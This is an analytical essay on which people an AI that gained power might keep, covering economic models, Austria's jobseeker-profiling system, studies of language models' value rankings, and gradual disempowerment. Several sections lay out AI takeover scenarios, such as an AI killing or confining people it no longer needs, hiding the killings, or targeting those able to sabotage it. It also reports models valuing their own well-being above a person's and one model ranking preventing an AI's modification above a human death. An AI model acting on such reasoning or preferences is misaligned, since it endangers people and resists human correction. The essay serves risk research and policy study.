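Lasting usefulness would bring a different danger. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that an AI with a permanent use for humans would have no reason to limit itself to the people alive today. It could clone or genetically engineer people who suited its purpose better, and house them as cheaply as possible. Farmers did this with chickens. They bred some to lay faster and others to have breasts so heavy that some can't walk, and factory farms kept hens in miserable conditions because that produced the most eggs. Start-ups are now trying to replace even these animals by making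 meat without them.

A child takes well over a decade to grow up, so in the illustration breeding better workers would take far too long. It would be worthwhile only if people stayed useful for decades. Either machines catch up quickly and the AI has no more use for today's people, or they catch up slowly and it has time to raise better workers. Usefulness therefore protects people alive today temporarily at most, although with slow progress that could mean for the rest of their lives.

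### A model in which people who know less than AI lose their jobs

Economists have studied a similar kind of sorting in the labour market. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to a standard model of how firms organise knowledge. Garicano (2025) builds on their work in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for a volume on transformative AI from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

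In the model, work consists of solving problems. Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1 and can solve that fraction of the problems she meets. When she fails, she can pass the problem to someone who knows more, who then has to spend time on it. The AI also has a knowledge level. Who keeps a job depends on whether the AI is autonomous, meaning it can attempt a problem without human involvement, and on whether there is more computing power than there are problems worth solving.

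| Conditions | Who works | Where the income goes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce computing power | Everyone | To the owners of computing power, and to people whose work saves it or who solve what AI can't |
| Plentiful computing power, autonomous AI | Only people who know more than the AI | Mostly to whoever owns the problems, meaning the opportunities to do paid work |
| Plentiful computing power, AI that needs a person for every problem | Everyone, as the AI's assistants | To workers, with smaller gaps in pay |

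The second row is the one that resembles the sorting hypothesis. Suppose an autonomous AI can solve the easiest 70 of every 100 problems. Someone who can solve only the easiest 60 loses her job, because the AI can solve all of those. Someone who can solve the easiest 80 keeps hers, handling the ten problems that she can solve and the AI can't. If the AI improves until it can solve the easiest 85, she loses her job too. As in the illustration, the group that remains shrinks as the AI improves.

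Garicano doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. Firms can create new problems for AI to work on by turning messy needs into clear tasks whose results someone can check. If this costs less than the AI's work on the task is worth, firms keep doing it until computing power is scarce again, and people at every level of knowledge can earn a wage. He also stresses that an AI's autonomy matters more than its ability. He reports that demand for radiologists and their pay are at record highs, because hospitals still need a person to deal with unusual cases and take legal responsibility. This is despite AI beating radiologists on some tests soon after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training for the job.

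The model is about employment. Nobody in it has an upkeep cost, and nobody dies. People who lose their jobs might live on savings or be supported by relatives or the state, but the model doesn't describe what happens to them. To explain who lives and who dies, it would have to include a ruler who controls everything these people could live on and refuses to support them.

The model also ranks people only by knowledge, whereas an AI without good robots might care more about their hands.

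### Dependants, resistance and guards

The keep-or-replace rule treats each person separately, but workers need farmers to feed them, doctors to treat them and families to live with. Suppose each useful worker in the illustration needs three others to keep going, so that each group of four has an upkeep of 80. Ignoring any other work the supporters do, the AI would keep everyone in year 0: the top 250 workers and their 750 supporters. In years 1 and 2 it would keep only the top 50 workers and their 150 supporters, and in year 3 it would keep no one. Compared with treating each person separately, the AI would keep more people at first but would stop keeping anyone two years sooner.

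Children would be in the weakest position, because an AI that expected to need people for only five years would gain nothing from teaching a baby. It would have to keep children for the sake of their parents, who might otherwise refuse to work.

Killing some people could also turn the rest against the AI. Turchin warns his imagined reader that any attempt at mass killing would increase resistance and make people more likely to switch the AI off. The illustration gives a rough idea of how much this would deter it. Killing the 300 people whose work it doesn't need would save the AI 6,000 units of upkeep a year. The other 700 do work that would cost 58,500 to replace, so the AI would lose overall if the killing made them work even 11% less.

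The deterrent weakens quickly, though. If the AI spared everyone in year 0 and considered keeping only the best 250 in year 1, the output of those 250 would have to fall by about 37% for the AI to be worse off. By year 2, even a complete strike wouldn't deter it, because the upkeep of the whole population costs more than all its work is worth. From then on, survivors could deter the AI only by threatening to destroy something. The AI might also conceal the killing, or blame it on an accident or a disease.

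Human resistance can deter an AI from killing people, but it can also give the AI a reason to kill them. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, suggests that an AI without complete control might kill most people because they still threatened it slightly. It would then be selecting people by danger instead of usefulness, which could nearly reverse who survives. For example, the engineers who keep data centres running are among the most useful people to an AI, but they also know best how to sabotage it or build a rival.

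Supervision adds to upkeep. If guards and monitoring take 15 units per person, upkeep rises to 35, so the AI stops keeping the 450 at once and has no use for anyone by year 4. The AI could reduce supervision by keeping its workers content, but their comfort would use up some of the units saved, and they might want their friends and parents to survive too.

### Usefulness in emergencies

People might be of little use to AI in an ordinary year but very useful after a disaster. Lo and Zhao (2026) model this kind of usefulness in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. AI systems that share software and infrastructure can fail together and may need people to restore them. If people restore the systems that have helped them and leave the others broken, helpful systems become more common over time, even if no AI plans this or cares about people.

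The protection works only if people can tell which systems have helped them and the systems aren't too good at repairing themselves. It can also wear off without any new technology, if AI systems become so numerous that people can restore only a few of them. Lo and Zhao find that if AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive the human population to zero. As the population falls, more AI systems stay broken after each failure, and the remaining ones do people less harm.

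This result covers only the number of people. The model treats them as a single population that grows or shrinks, so it can't show whether repair workers would outlive everyone else. In reality, a group of technicians might be enough to do the repairs.

Lo and Zhao also show why the number of AIs matters. Every AI system can benefit from a thriving human population, including systems that did nothing to support it. A system that spends resources on people may therefore lose ground to rivals that don't. By the same logic, several competing AIs might let workers die whom a single AI would have found worth keeping, because each would prefer that the others supported them.

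### Neglect, confinement and pensions

An AI that stopped needing someone could neglect her, confine her or support her without asking for work, instead of killing her. Neglect takes the least effort, and its effects depend on what the AI leaves people to live on. People with farmland and clean water might manage well, but most people in a city that had lost its power and food deliveries would starve or flee.

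Confinement would free the land for other uses. Turchin estimates that a space habitat would need at least ten tons of material per person, or around 100 billion tons for all of humanity. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much. A habitat for a small group might weigh only a few thousand tons. Keeping only a small group would save nearly all of the material, which would matter little to an AI that could mine whole planets but might be decisive for one that had only just begun to build in space.

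A pension means supporting people after their work is no longer worth their upkeep. In year 0 of the illustration, supporting the 300 would take 6,000 of the 44,500 units that the AI gains from the other 700, or about 13%. The AI might do this to keep the workers' goodwill. By year 5 it would have no workers left, so it would continue the pensions only if it cared about people or had made a promise it couldn't break.

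### What has been written about whom an AI would keep

Very few authors have asked directly which people an AI would choose. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) tells a story in which an AI starts a war between major powers and releases engineered diseases. It recruits human collaborators to help it win and, after winning, confines the few survivors to managed environments. People are useful to this AI during the struggle, but once it has won, their usefulness is no longer an obvious reason to keep them.

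The most direct discussion is an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer using the name A. Nobody. The writer expects AI to kill everyone but explores, as a thought experiment, the slim chance that it would keep a few caretakers to repair its systems after a disaster. It would keep as few as possible, because each extra person would use resources and make a revolt harder to prevent. It would also control births. The writer suggests that it might let people have children as a reward for loyal service, so selection would continue into the next generation. The writer considers control of births the weakest part of the arrangement, since people have often resisted it.

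At the end of the essay, the writer asks ChatGPT what kind of person such an AI would select. It lists engineers, biologists, experts in disaster recovery, people with great physical endurance, cooperative people who like to follow instructions, and healthy people in their twenties. This list is a chatbot's guess, not evidence of what any AI would do. It also combines qualities that rarely occur together, since few people in their twenties have long experience of repairing power stations. The writer admits that the essay is highly speculative and falls short of the usual standard of rigour.

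Turchin gives a reason for an AI to keep people regardless of their present skills. If it spares them, it can still find a use for them later, whereas killing everyone can't be undone. This is a reason to keep some people, but not necessarily billions, because a varied sample might preserve most of the possible uses. The AI also wouldn't yet know what it might want people for, so their current jobs would be a poor guide to whom to include.

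## Evidence from AI systems that already rank people

An AI that sorted people by usefulness would need a way to grade them, and some software already does something similar. Austria's public employment service built a system to predict who would find a job. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also rank people when researchers make them choose.

### Austria's jobseekers

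In October 2018, the Austrian employment service (AMS) announced a system that would sort its clients into three groups. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, 2020) reconstructed how it worked from technical papers, policy documents and the service's replies to official inquiries.

| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high prospects | At least 66% for three months' work within the next seven months | Less, because they would probably find work without training |
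| B, medium prospects | Everyone else | Most of the money for training and similar programmes |
| C, low prospects | At most 25% for six months' work within the next two years | Less from the AMS, with an outside organisation supervising them |

The service planned to spend less on both the easiest and the hardest people to place, because it wanted to spend its money where it expected to change the outcome.

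The predictions came from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Each characteristic has a weight, which the developers estimated from the records of past jobseekers. The system adds up the weights that apply to a person and converts the total, s, into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The characteristics included sex, age, citizenship, education, health, care duties, type of occupation, past employment and the state of the local labour market. The developers fitted 96 versions of the model to cover different work histories and stages of unemployment.

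In the published example model, being a woman had a weight of −0.14, which would lower a 50% chance of finding work to about 46.5%. This difference matters most near a cut-off. A woman who would otherwise score just above 66% could drop into group B and get more support than an otherwise identical man, while one who would otherwise score just above 25% could drop into group C and get less.

The model grouped age into three brackets, so one birthday could change a person's score considerably. It reduced disability and illness to a single yes-or-no entry for "health impairment". It counted care duties only for women, and the head of the AMS justified this by saying that care duties had hardly any effect on men's job prospects in the data.

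The AMS argued that the weights reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This is a reasonable defence of the predictions, which would be less accurate if they left out discrimination by employers, but a weaker defence of giving people less help. Allhutter and colleagues warn that someone placed in group C may stay unemployed partly because she was refused training, and her record would then help to confirm the next prediction. They also point out that the AMS could legally have used data on employers' hiring behaviour but chose not to. Nearly everything in the model therefore described the jobseeker, even though many of the weights reflected what employers do.

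### How accurate the predictions were

The developers reported a precision of 80–84% for group A and 81–91% for group C. Precision is the share of people placed in a group who turn out to belong there. It doesn't count people the system should have put in the group but didn't.

Allhutter and colleagues illustrate the problem with a population in which 30 out of 100 people belong in group A. One system places 30 people in the group, 24 of them correctly. Another places only ten there, eight of them correctly. Both have a precision of 80%, but the first sorts 88 of the 100 people correctly and the second only 76. The AMS also said it had chosen the cut-offs so that most misclassified people would end up in group B, where they would still get full support.

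The model left out motivation and social skills because they were hard to measure. The AMS expected its case workers to make up for this, although it said the case workers' assessments had been more pessimistic than the model's.

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, could predict who would find work, but even an accurate prediction may be a poor guide to who would benefit most from help. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation published by the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, found that moving resources from people with low job prospects to those with medium prospects did not produce the expected savings. It also found no systematic evidence that training and other programmes worked less well for people with low prospects.

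### Court rulings and the ban on social scoring

The AMS began testing the system in November 2018 and planned to use it nationwide from 2020, then from 2021. In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned the system because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in favor of the AMS that December, but the authority appealed to a higher court, which ordered a new review.

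On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the system complied with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the decisive point was that advisers kept full control over each decision and could overrule the software. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

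The ruling relies heavily on a safeguard that may not work well in practice. Allhutter and colleagues cite a similar Polish system, in which counsellors hardly ever changed the computer's suggested category. An Austrian adviser who disagreed with the software would have to find time to explain why, and the AMS had introduced the system partly to save time.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and forbids some rankings altogether. Its ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025 to both public bodies and companies. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment:

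- treatment in a setting unrelated to the one in which the data arose;
- treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour.

A city that refused people housing because of how they behaved online would be an obvious case of the first category. The Austrian system is probably outside that category, since it uses employment records to make decisions about employment. Someone could still argue that it falls under the second, for example because of the weight it gives to a person's sex. The Act generally treats AI for recruitment, or for deciding who gets public benefits, as high-risk, so it is legal but subject to duties such as human oversight.

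The ban on social scoring therefore still allows many kinds of ranking by usefulness. Grading job applicants by how much they are likely to produce does not by itself count as social scoring. The law also protects people only while those in power obey it, and a government that wanted to abandon its less productive citizens could try to repeal it first.

### Exchange rates between lives

The Austrian system ranked people because its developers built it to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for rankings that developers had not intended. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

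They then fitted a utility scale to these choices, meaning a set of numbers in which a preferred outcome gets a higher number. Because models sometimes answer inconsistently, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average about 92% of the time.

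The scale fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sets of three options. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models acquire coherent value systems as they get larger, without anyone planning it.

To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve for each country X:

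U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants specific to that country. The exchange rate between two countries comes from the numbers of lives at which their curves give the same utility. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people.

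A large exchange rate can reflect either a strong preference between nationalities or a weak preference for more lives over fewer. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a, so a small value of a can turn a slight preference into a huge ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.1, the difference in b is 0.23 and every outcome has a spread of 0.5. The exchange rate is ten to one, but the model would choose one life from the favoured country over one from the other only about 63% of the time. It would choose ten lives over one in the same country equally often.

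The rankings also had no obvious link to usefulness. GPT-4o ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives, an order that is hard to explain by what people in those countries could do for an AI.

### A neutral option and a change of wording

The forced choice attracted the most direct criticism. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs drawn from 11 of the same countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. When the scale had a fifth point for "No preference", GPT-4o chose that point for every pair.

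This is strong evidence that GPT-4o doesn't rank nationalities when it has a neutral option, but it doesn't rule out a leaning. Developers train chatbots to avoid saying that some lives are worth more, so "No preference" could be a learned answer that hides a leaning. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly. A leaning could still matter if someone used the model for a decision with no neutral option, such as which of two patients gets the last hospital bed.

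Khan and colleagues also tested five models on survey questions about values. Listing the answer options in reverse order, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' answers by more than human answers typically differ between countries. Mazeika and colleagues had partly allowed for this by averaging over both orders, but averaging can't show which version of a question reflects what a model would do in practice.

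Wording can also change which model looks more willing to sacrifice people. An earlier study found that o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, was much more utilitarian than GPT-4o in the trolley dilemma, where pulling a lever kills one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the test with reworded prompts. The original prompts asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?") and named the dilemma instead of describing it. When the new prompts did neither, GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers 99–100% of the time, and all four models in the new test agreed.

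### Newer models

The blogger Arctotherium used much the same method and found similar rankings in later models, from 2025. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the main results. GPT-5 valued the lives of most racial groups almost equally, but valued white people's lives one twentieth as much. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people from a terminal illness one eighth as much as saving black people. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, valued lives roughly equally across race and sex.

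This informal test was not peer-reviewed, and the objections to forced choices and exchange rates apply to it too. In the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants almost seven times as much as skilled immigrants, the opposite of what one would expect if it were ranking people by their economic value. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, did value skilled immigrants about one and a half times as much as immigrants in general, but it valued native-born Americans above both.

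In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether such rankings hold when a model is doing a task. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between outcomes, either as a standalone question or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed across these settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings. Saving lives still ranked above receiving money, for example.

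The finer comparisons were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one setting as in another. This ratio is a simpler measure than the curves Mazeika and colleagues used, so the two sets of exchange rates aren't directly comparable. Human life was one of the least stable categories. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from being modified above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

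A separate test on rankings of countries helps to rule out random noise. In one of the models, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how much randomness the model used. Trhlik and colleagues therefore treat a model as having a set of rankings, each tied to a kind of task. If they are right, a test in one setting can't show how a model would rank people in another, such as managing a workforce or a hospital.

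### A preference for machine-written text

An AI could also favour some people indirectly, through how they present themselves. Laurito and colleagues tested this in *AI–AI Bias*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. They borrowed their design from studies of job discrimination, in which employers receive similar applications under different names. AI models chose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model.

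The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several freely downloadable ones, consistently favoured the option that a language model had described. The machine-written descriptions might simply have been better, so Laurito and colleagues gave the same kind of choice to 13 human research assistants. The assistants also leaned towards machine-written text in some categories, but less than the models did, and the gap was largest for products. The researchers treat the models' extra preference as the sign of bias.

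The human comparison is the weakest part of the study because it relied on only thirteen research assistants, who may not judge an advertisement as ordinary customers would. The models date from 2024 or earlier. A preference for a style of writing is also different from a preference for AI systems over people, since a person who used a chatbot to write her description would benefit too.

Laurito and colleagues suggest that future AI systems might discriminate against humans as a class and give an unfair advantage to AI agents and to people who use AI. For example, if an employer used a language model to screen job applications, an applicant who wrote her own letter might lose to a less able one who had a chatbot write theirs. An AI with this bias would make mistakes when selecting people by usefulness, even if it was trying to be accurate.

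### From a ranking to a motive

A model might rank one outcome above another and still do nothing to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first worked out how each model ranked public policies, animal species, and human lives by nationality and religion. The rankings were coherent and correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices the researchers held back.

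They then asked each model to produce essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told the model that if its work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which came from near the top or near the bottom of that model's ranking. A panel of other language models compared the results without knowing which outcome the model had been promised.

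| What the researchers varied | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A favoured outcome against a disfavoured one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to work hard against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A direct appeal improved the models' work, so they could do better, but the prospect of saving the lives they ranked highest didn't improve it. They wrote worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, so the promised outcome could affect their work. The difference may be because Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

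The experiment tested only how well a model writes, but a ranking could affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier research in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Such preferences could harm people if an official or company relied on a model's advice about whom to help.

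An AI that sorted people for its own ends would have to want something, work out which people helped it get that, and treat them accordingly without being asked. None of these experiments tested for that combination, and their rankings did not correspond to what people could do for an AI. The Austrian system came closest to sorting people by usefulness, but the employment service chose the goal, set the cut-offs and decided what each group would lose.

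## How states and firms could stop needing most people

Austria's employment service planned to spend less on the jobseekers with the worst prospects, but politicians still needed those people's votes, and the state still depended on taxes from people like them. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies could lose their practical reasons for looking after most people, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

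### Harari's useless class

The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised the phrase "useless class" with his book *Homo Deus*. Smith (2016), in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, reported on Harari's talk about the book in London in September 2016. Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from the book, argues that AI could create a huge new class of people, as industrialisation created the working class. They would have no economic, political or even artistic value, and nobody would be able to find them work.

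Harari holds that living things are algorithms shaped by evolution, and that a calculation gives the same result whatever the calculator is made of. He therefore sees no reason to expect people to keep any ability that machines can't match. A machine doesn't even have to match the whole person to take their job. A robot taxi driver only has to drive, whereas a robot hunter-gatherer would have to make spear points, find safe mushrooms and bandage wounds.

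Harari also cites a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation within 20 years. It put the chance of losing their jobs to algorithms by 2033 at 94% for waiters and 0.7% for archaeologists. But someone who loses a job isn't necessarily unemployable. Harari thinks new jobs would help only if people did them better than algorithms. That test is too strict, because comparative advantage could leave people with some work even if AI were better at everything, though the work might not pay enough to live on.

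Harari thinks it will probably be feasible to feed and support people who do nothing, and he worries more about how they would fill their time, perhaps with drugs and computer games. He doesn't predict that useless people would die, and mentions extermination only as a warning from others, including Bostrom. In a speech at Davos in 2020, he explained that by "useless" he meant useless to the economic and political system, not to friends and family. He also said that irrelevance was much worse than exploitation. Exploited workers can go on strike, but nobody would notice a strike by people whose work wasn't needed.

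### What ties institutions to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how that irrelevance could spread from work to politics and culture. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and none of them can function without human work and thought. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

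In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. A worker can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages too. If AI did the work, less money would go to people like her, and businesses would have less reason to care what she wanted.

In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrated the pressure on employers with an imaginary company, Hammer Co. Its boss has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to fire anyone. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the boss has to replace the workers or go out of business.

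The example shows how firms could discard people without wishing them harm. It is less convincing for a whole country, because a government could tax or restrict hammer robots for every firm at once. Foreign companies would then have an advantage, so Kulveit and colleagues think such measures would depend on international coordination.

Rising pay wouldn't show that people were safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages grow while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. If firms and students expected AI to replace human skills, they might stop investing in those skills, which would make replacement more likely. Margaret Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people lose skills they don't practise, so there may be nobody left who can repair the systems when they fail. She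 wants companies to build in "strategic friction", meaning fixed points at which a person has to do part of the work.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A police officer can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats the families of its soldiers risks a coup. Even totalitarian rulers need people to staff their security services. AI could provide the revenue and do the work of soldiers and officials, and it could help a government predict and stop protests before they had any effect. Jan Kulveit told CBS News that states which don't need their citizens are less likely to be democratic.

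The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would disappear if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave the same way. The character spread between AI systems through the internet, but this still depended on people finding it interesting and sharing it.

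### Why paying people might not restore their influence

A government could tax AI profits and give everyone an income. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, expects a future with no jobs and high universal incomes and says he believes in that utopia, according to Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати*. The Bulgarian report covers an analysis by the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who describes this as a bargain in which people get cheap energy, new medicines and entertainment but give up their leading role in production, science and government.

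Kulveit and colleagues object that such payments would move the problem from the economy to the state. Governments that rely on taxes from their citizens have to keep those citizens productive and reasonably cooperative. A government that got its money from AI would no longer need to. It could also threaten to stop the payments its citizens depended on for their income, and they could not put pressure on it by withholding taxes.

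Companies that profited from AI could use their money to weaken the rules on it and to influence public opinion. A government that tried to protect people by regulating what AI systems told them would gain more power over what they see and hear. In both cases, people would rely more on a company or government that had less need of them.

Living on state money doesn't by itself make people powerless. In many democracies, retired people live largely on public pensions and still have plenty of political influence. But they share a country with workers and soldiers whom the state still needs. No country has held elections in which hardly any voters were useful to the government, so nobody knows how well voting alone would protect people.

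### From lost influence to poverty or death

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may stay well off but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on investments or public payments, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions | People can't afford land, energy or food, although the economy as a whole is rich |
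| Culture | Human art flourishes but matters less, as the art of many Indigenous peoples in North America does today | AI systems spread ideas that harm people or that people can't understand |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI advice that voters can't check | The state treats people as a threat or a nuisance, under laws they can't follow |

In the worst economic case, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Producers might also stop making things people need if computing paid better. Entertainment could stay cheap while food became unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of much the same path, from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs, and people who can't pay for what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come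 late, by ensuring that people's needs are met after AI has taken over the work.

Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. They quote Andrew Critch, who wrote in 2024 that humanity had a 50% chance of gradually ceding control to AI after its development and dying out as a result. The causes would be pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination. He placed most of this risk between 2030 and 2040 and expected the last deaths in the following decade.

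That is one researcher's personal estimate. Poverty alone wouldn't cause extinction, because people with farmland could feed themselves unless something took the land away or ruined it. An economy that didn't need people might ruin it through pollution, but a government that still protected its citizens' land and air could prevent this. For the process to kill everyone, governments would have to fail in this basic duty as well as stop listening to voters.

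If markets decided who survived, property would matter more than skill. A surgeon without savings might starve while an idle landowner lived on rent. But property might not protect its owners for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats kept enough to live on, but they lost power to other people rather than to an economy that could run without people.

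*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues share with Kasirzadeh, that AI keeps advancing while people lose influence. AI needs investors, chip factories and power grids, which a collapsing society might not maintain. If mass unemployment led to riots or a financial crash before machines could run these industries, AI progress might stop. People are therefore more likely to lose their influence in a country that stays rich and orderly, where they would have less reason to rebel and a better chance of being fed.

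### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the incentives of the people in charge. Its title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

Governments usually benefit from schools, roads and fair courts, because these help people earn more and pay more tax. A government that lives on oil has less reason to provide them. It can invest just enough to get the oil out of the ground and to the ports. Its citizens have little to bargain with, because the government isn't asking them for money.

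Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get most of their income from AI to behave much like states that depend on oil. They think the temptation would be stronger with AI. Oil eventually runs out, and it takes workers to extract it and officials to manage the income. AI would keep improving, and it could also replace the officials and the army.

People may always want some things made or done by other people, but someone has to pay for them. Parents may prefer a human teacher, for example, but if they have no income and the government gains nothing from educated children, the school might close even though everyone would like it to stay open.

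Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They think the curse would be taking hold when ordinary countries' revenue began to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But Norway treats its people very well, so getting a large share of revenue from such sources isn't by itself a reliable sign of neglect.

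Dictators with similar incomes from natural resources can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been very poor in the 1970s and then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's small circle controlled the money.

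The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute such differences to how threatened rulers feel. A ruler who fears a revolt may build clinics to prevent one. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would help people much once a government had advanced AI, because surveillance and cheap armed drones could make a revolt hopeless. A ruler could also withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed.

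Norway is their more hopeful case. It has saved its oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every citizen. But it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a free press when it found oil. Other research they cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. On this evidence, people would have the best chance of sharing in the wealth from AI if their institutions were strong before AI arrived.

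Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, also uses Norway as a counterexample, along with Australia, Chile and the United States. He argues against a different version of the curse, in which oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing. His examples show that the curse isn't a general law, but they don't show how governments behave when they don't need workers.

Norway shows that voters can claim a fair share of an oil windfall while the state also needs them for other things. Norwegians still have jobs, pay most of the state's non-oil revenue and serve in its army. The experience of oil states therefore can't show whether voters could claim that share through their votes alone.

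A reader who complained that *The Intelligence Curse* avoids mentioning extinction was told that the series was mainly for a different audience and that its recommendations made sense even if the risks were merely catastrophic. The person who replied also defended work on another danger, that governments might fight one another with increasingly dangerous AI and care little how many people died. Such a war would lead from neglect to mass death more directly than poverty would, because a government that no longer needed its population would lose less if most of it died.

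### What it would cost to keep everyone

Greenblatt, who estimated the deaths from an AI takeover, thinks people could keep control if their AI systems obeyed them. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, he imagined an AI company A that wants power to go to its AI systems, competing with an AI company B that wants its human members to stay in charge. If B knows how to make AI obedient, its systems can compete for power exactly as A's do and still let B's people decide how to use what they win. B's chance of beating A is then close to 50%.

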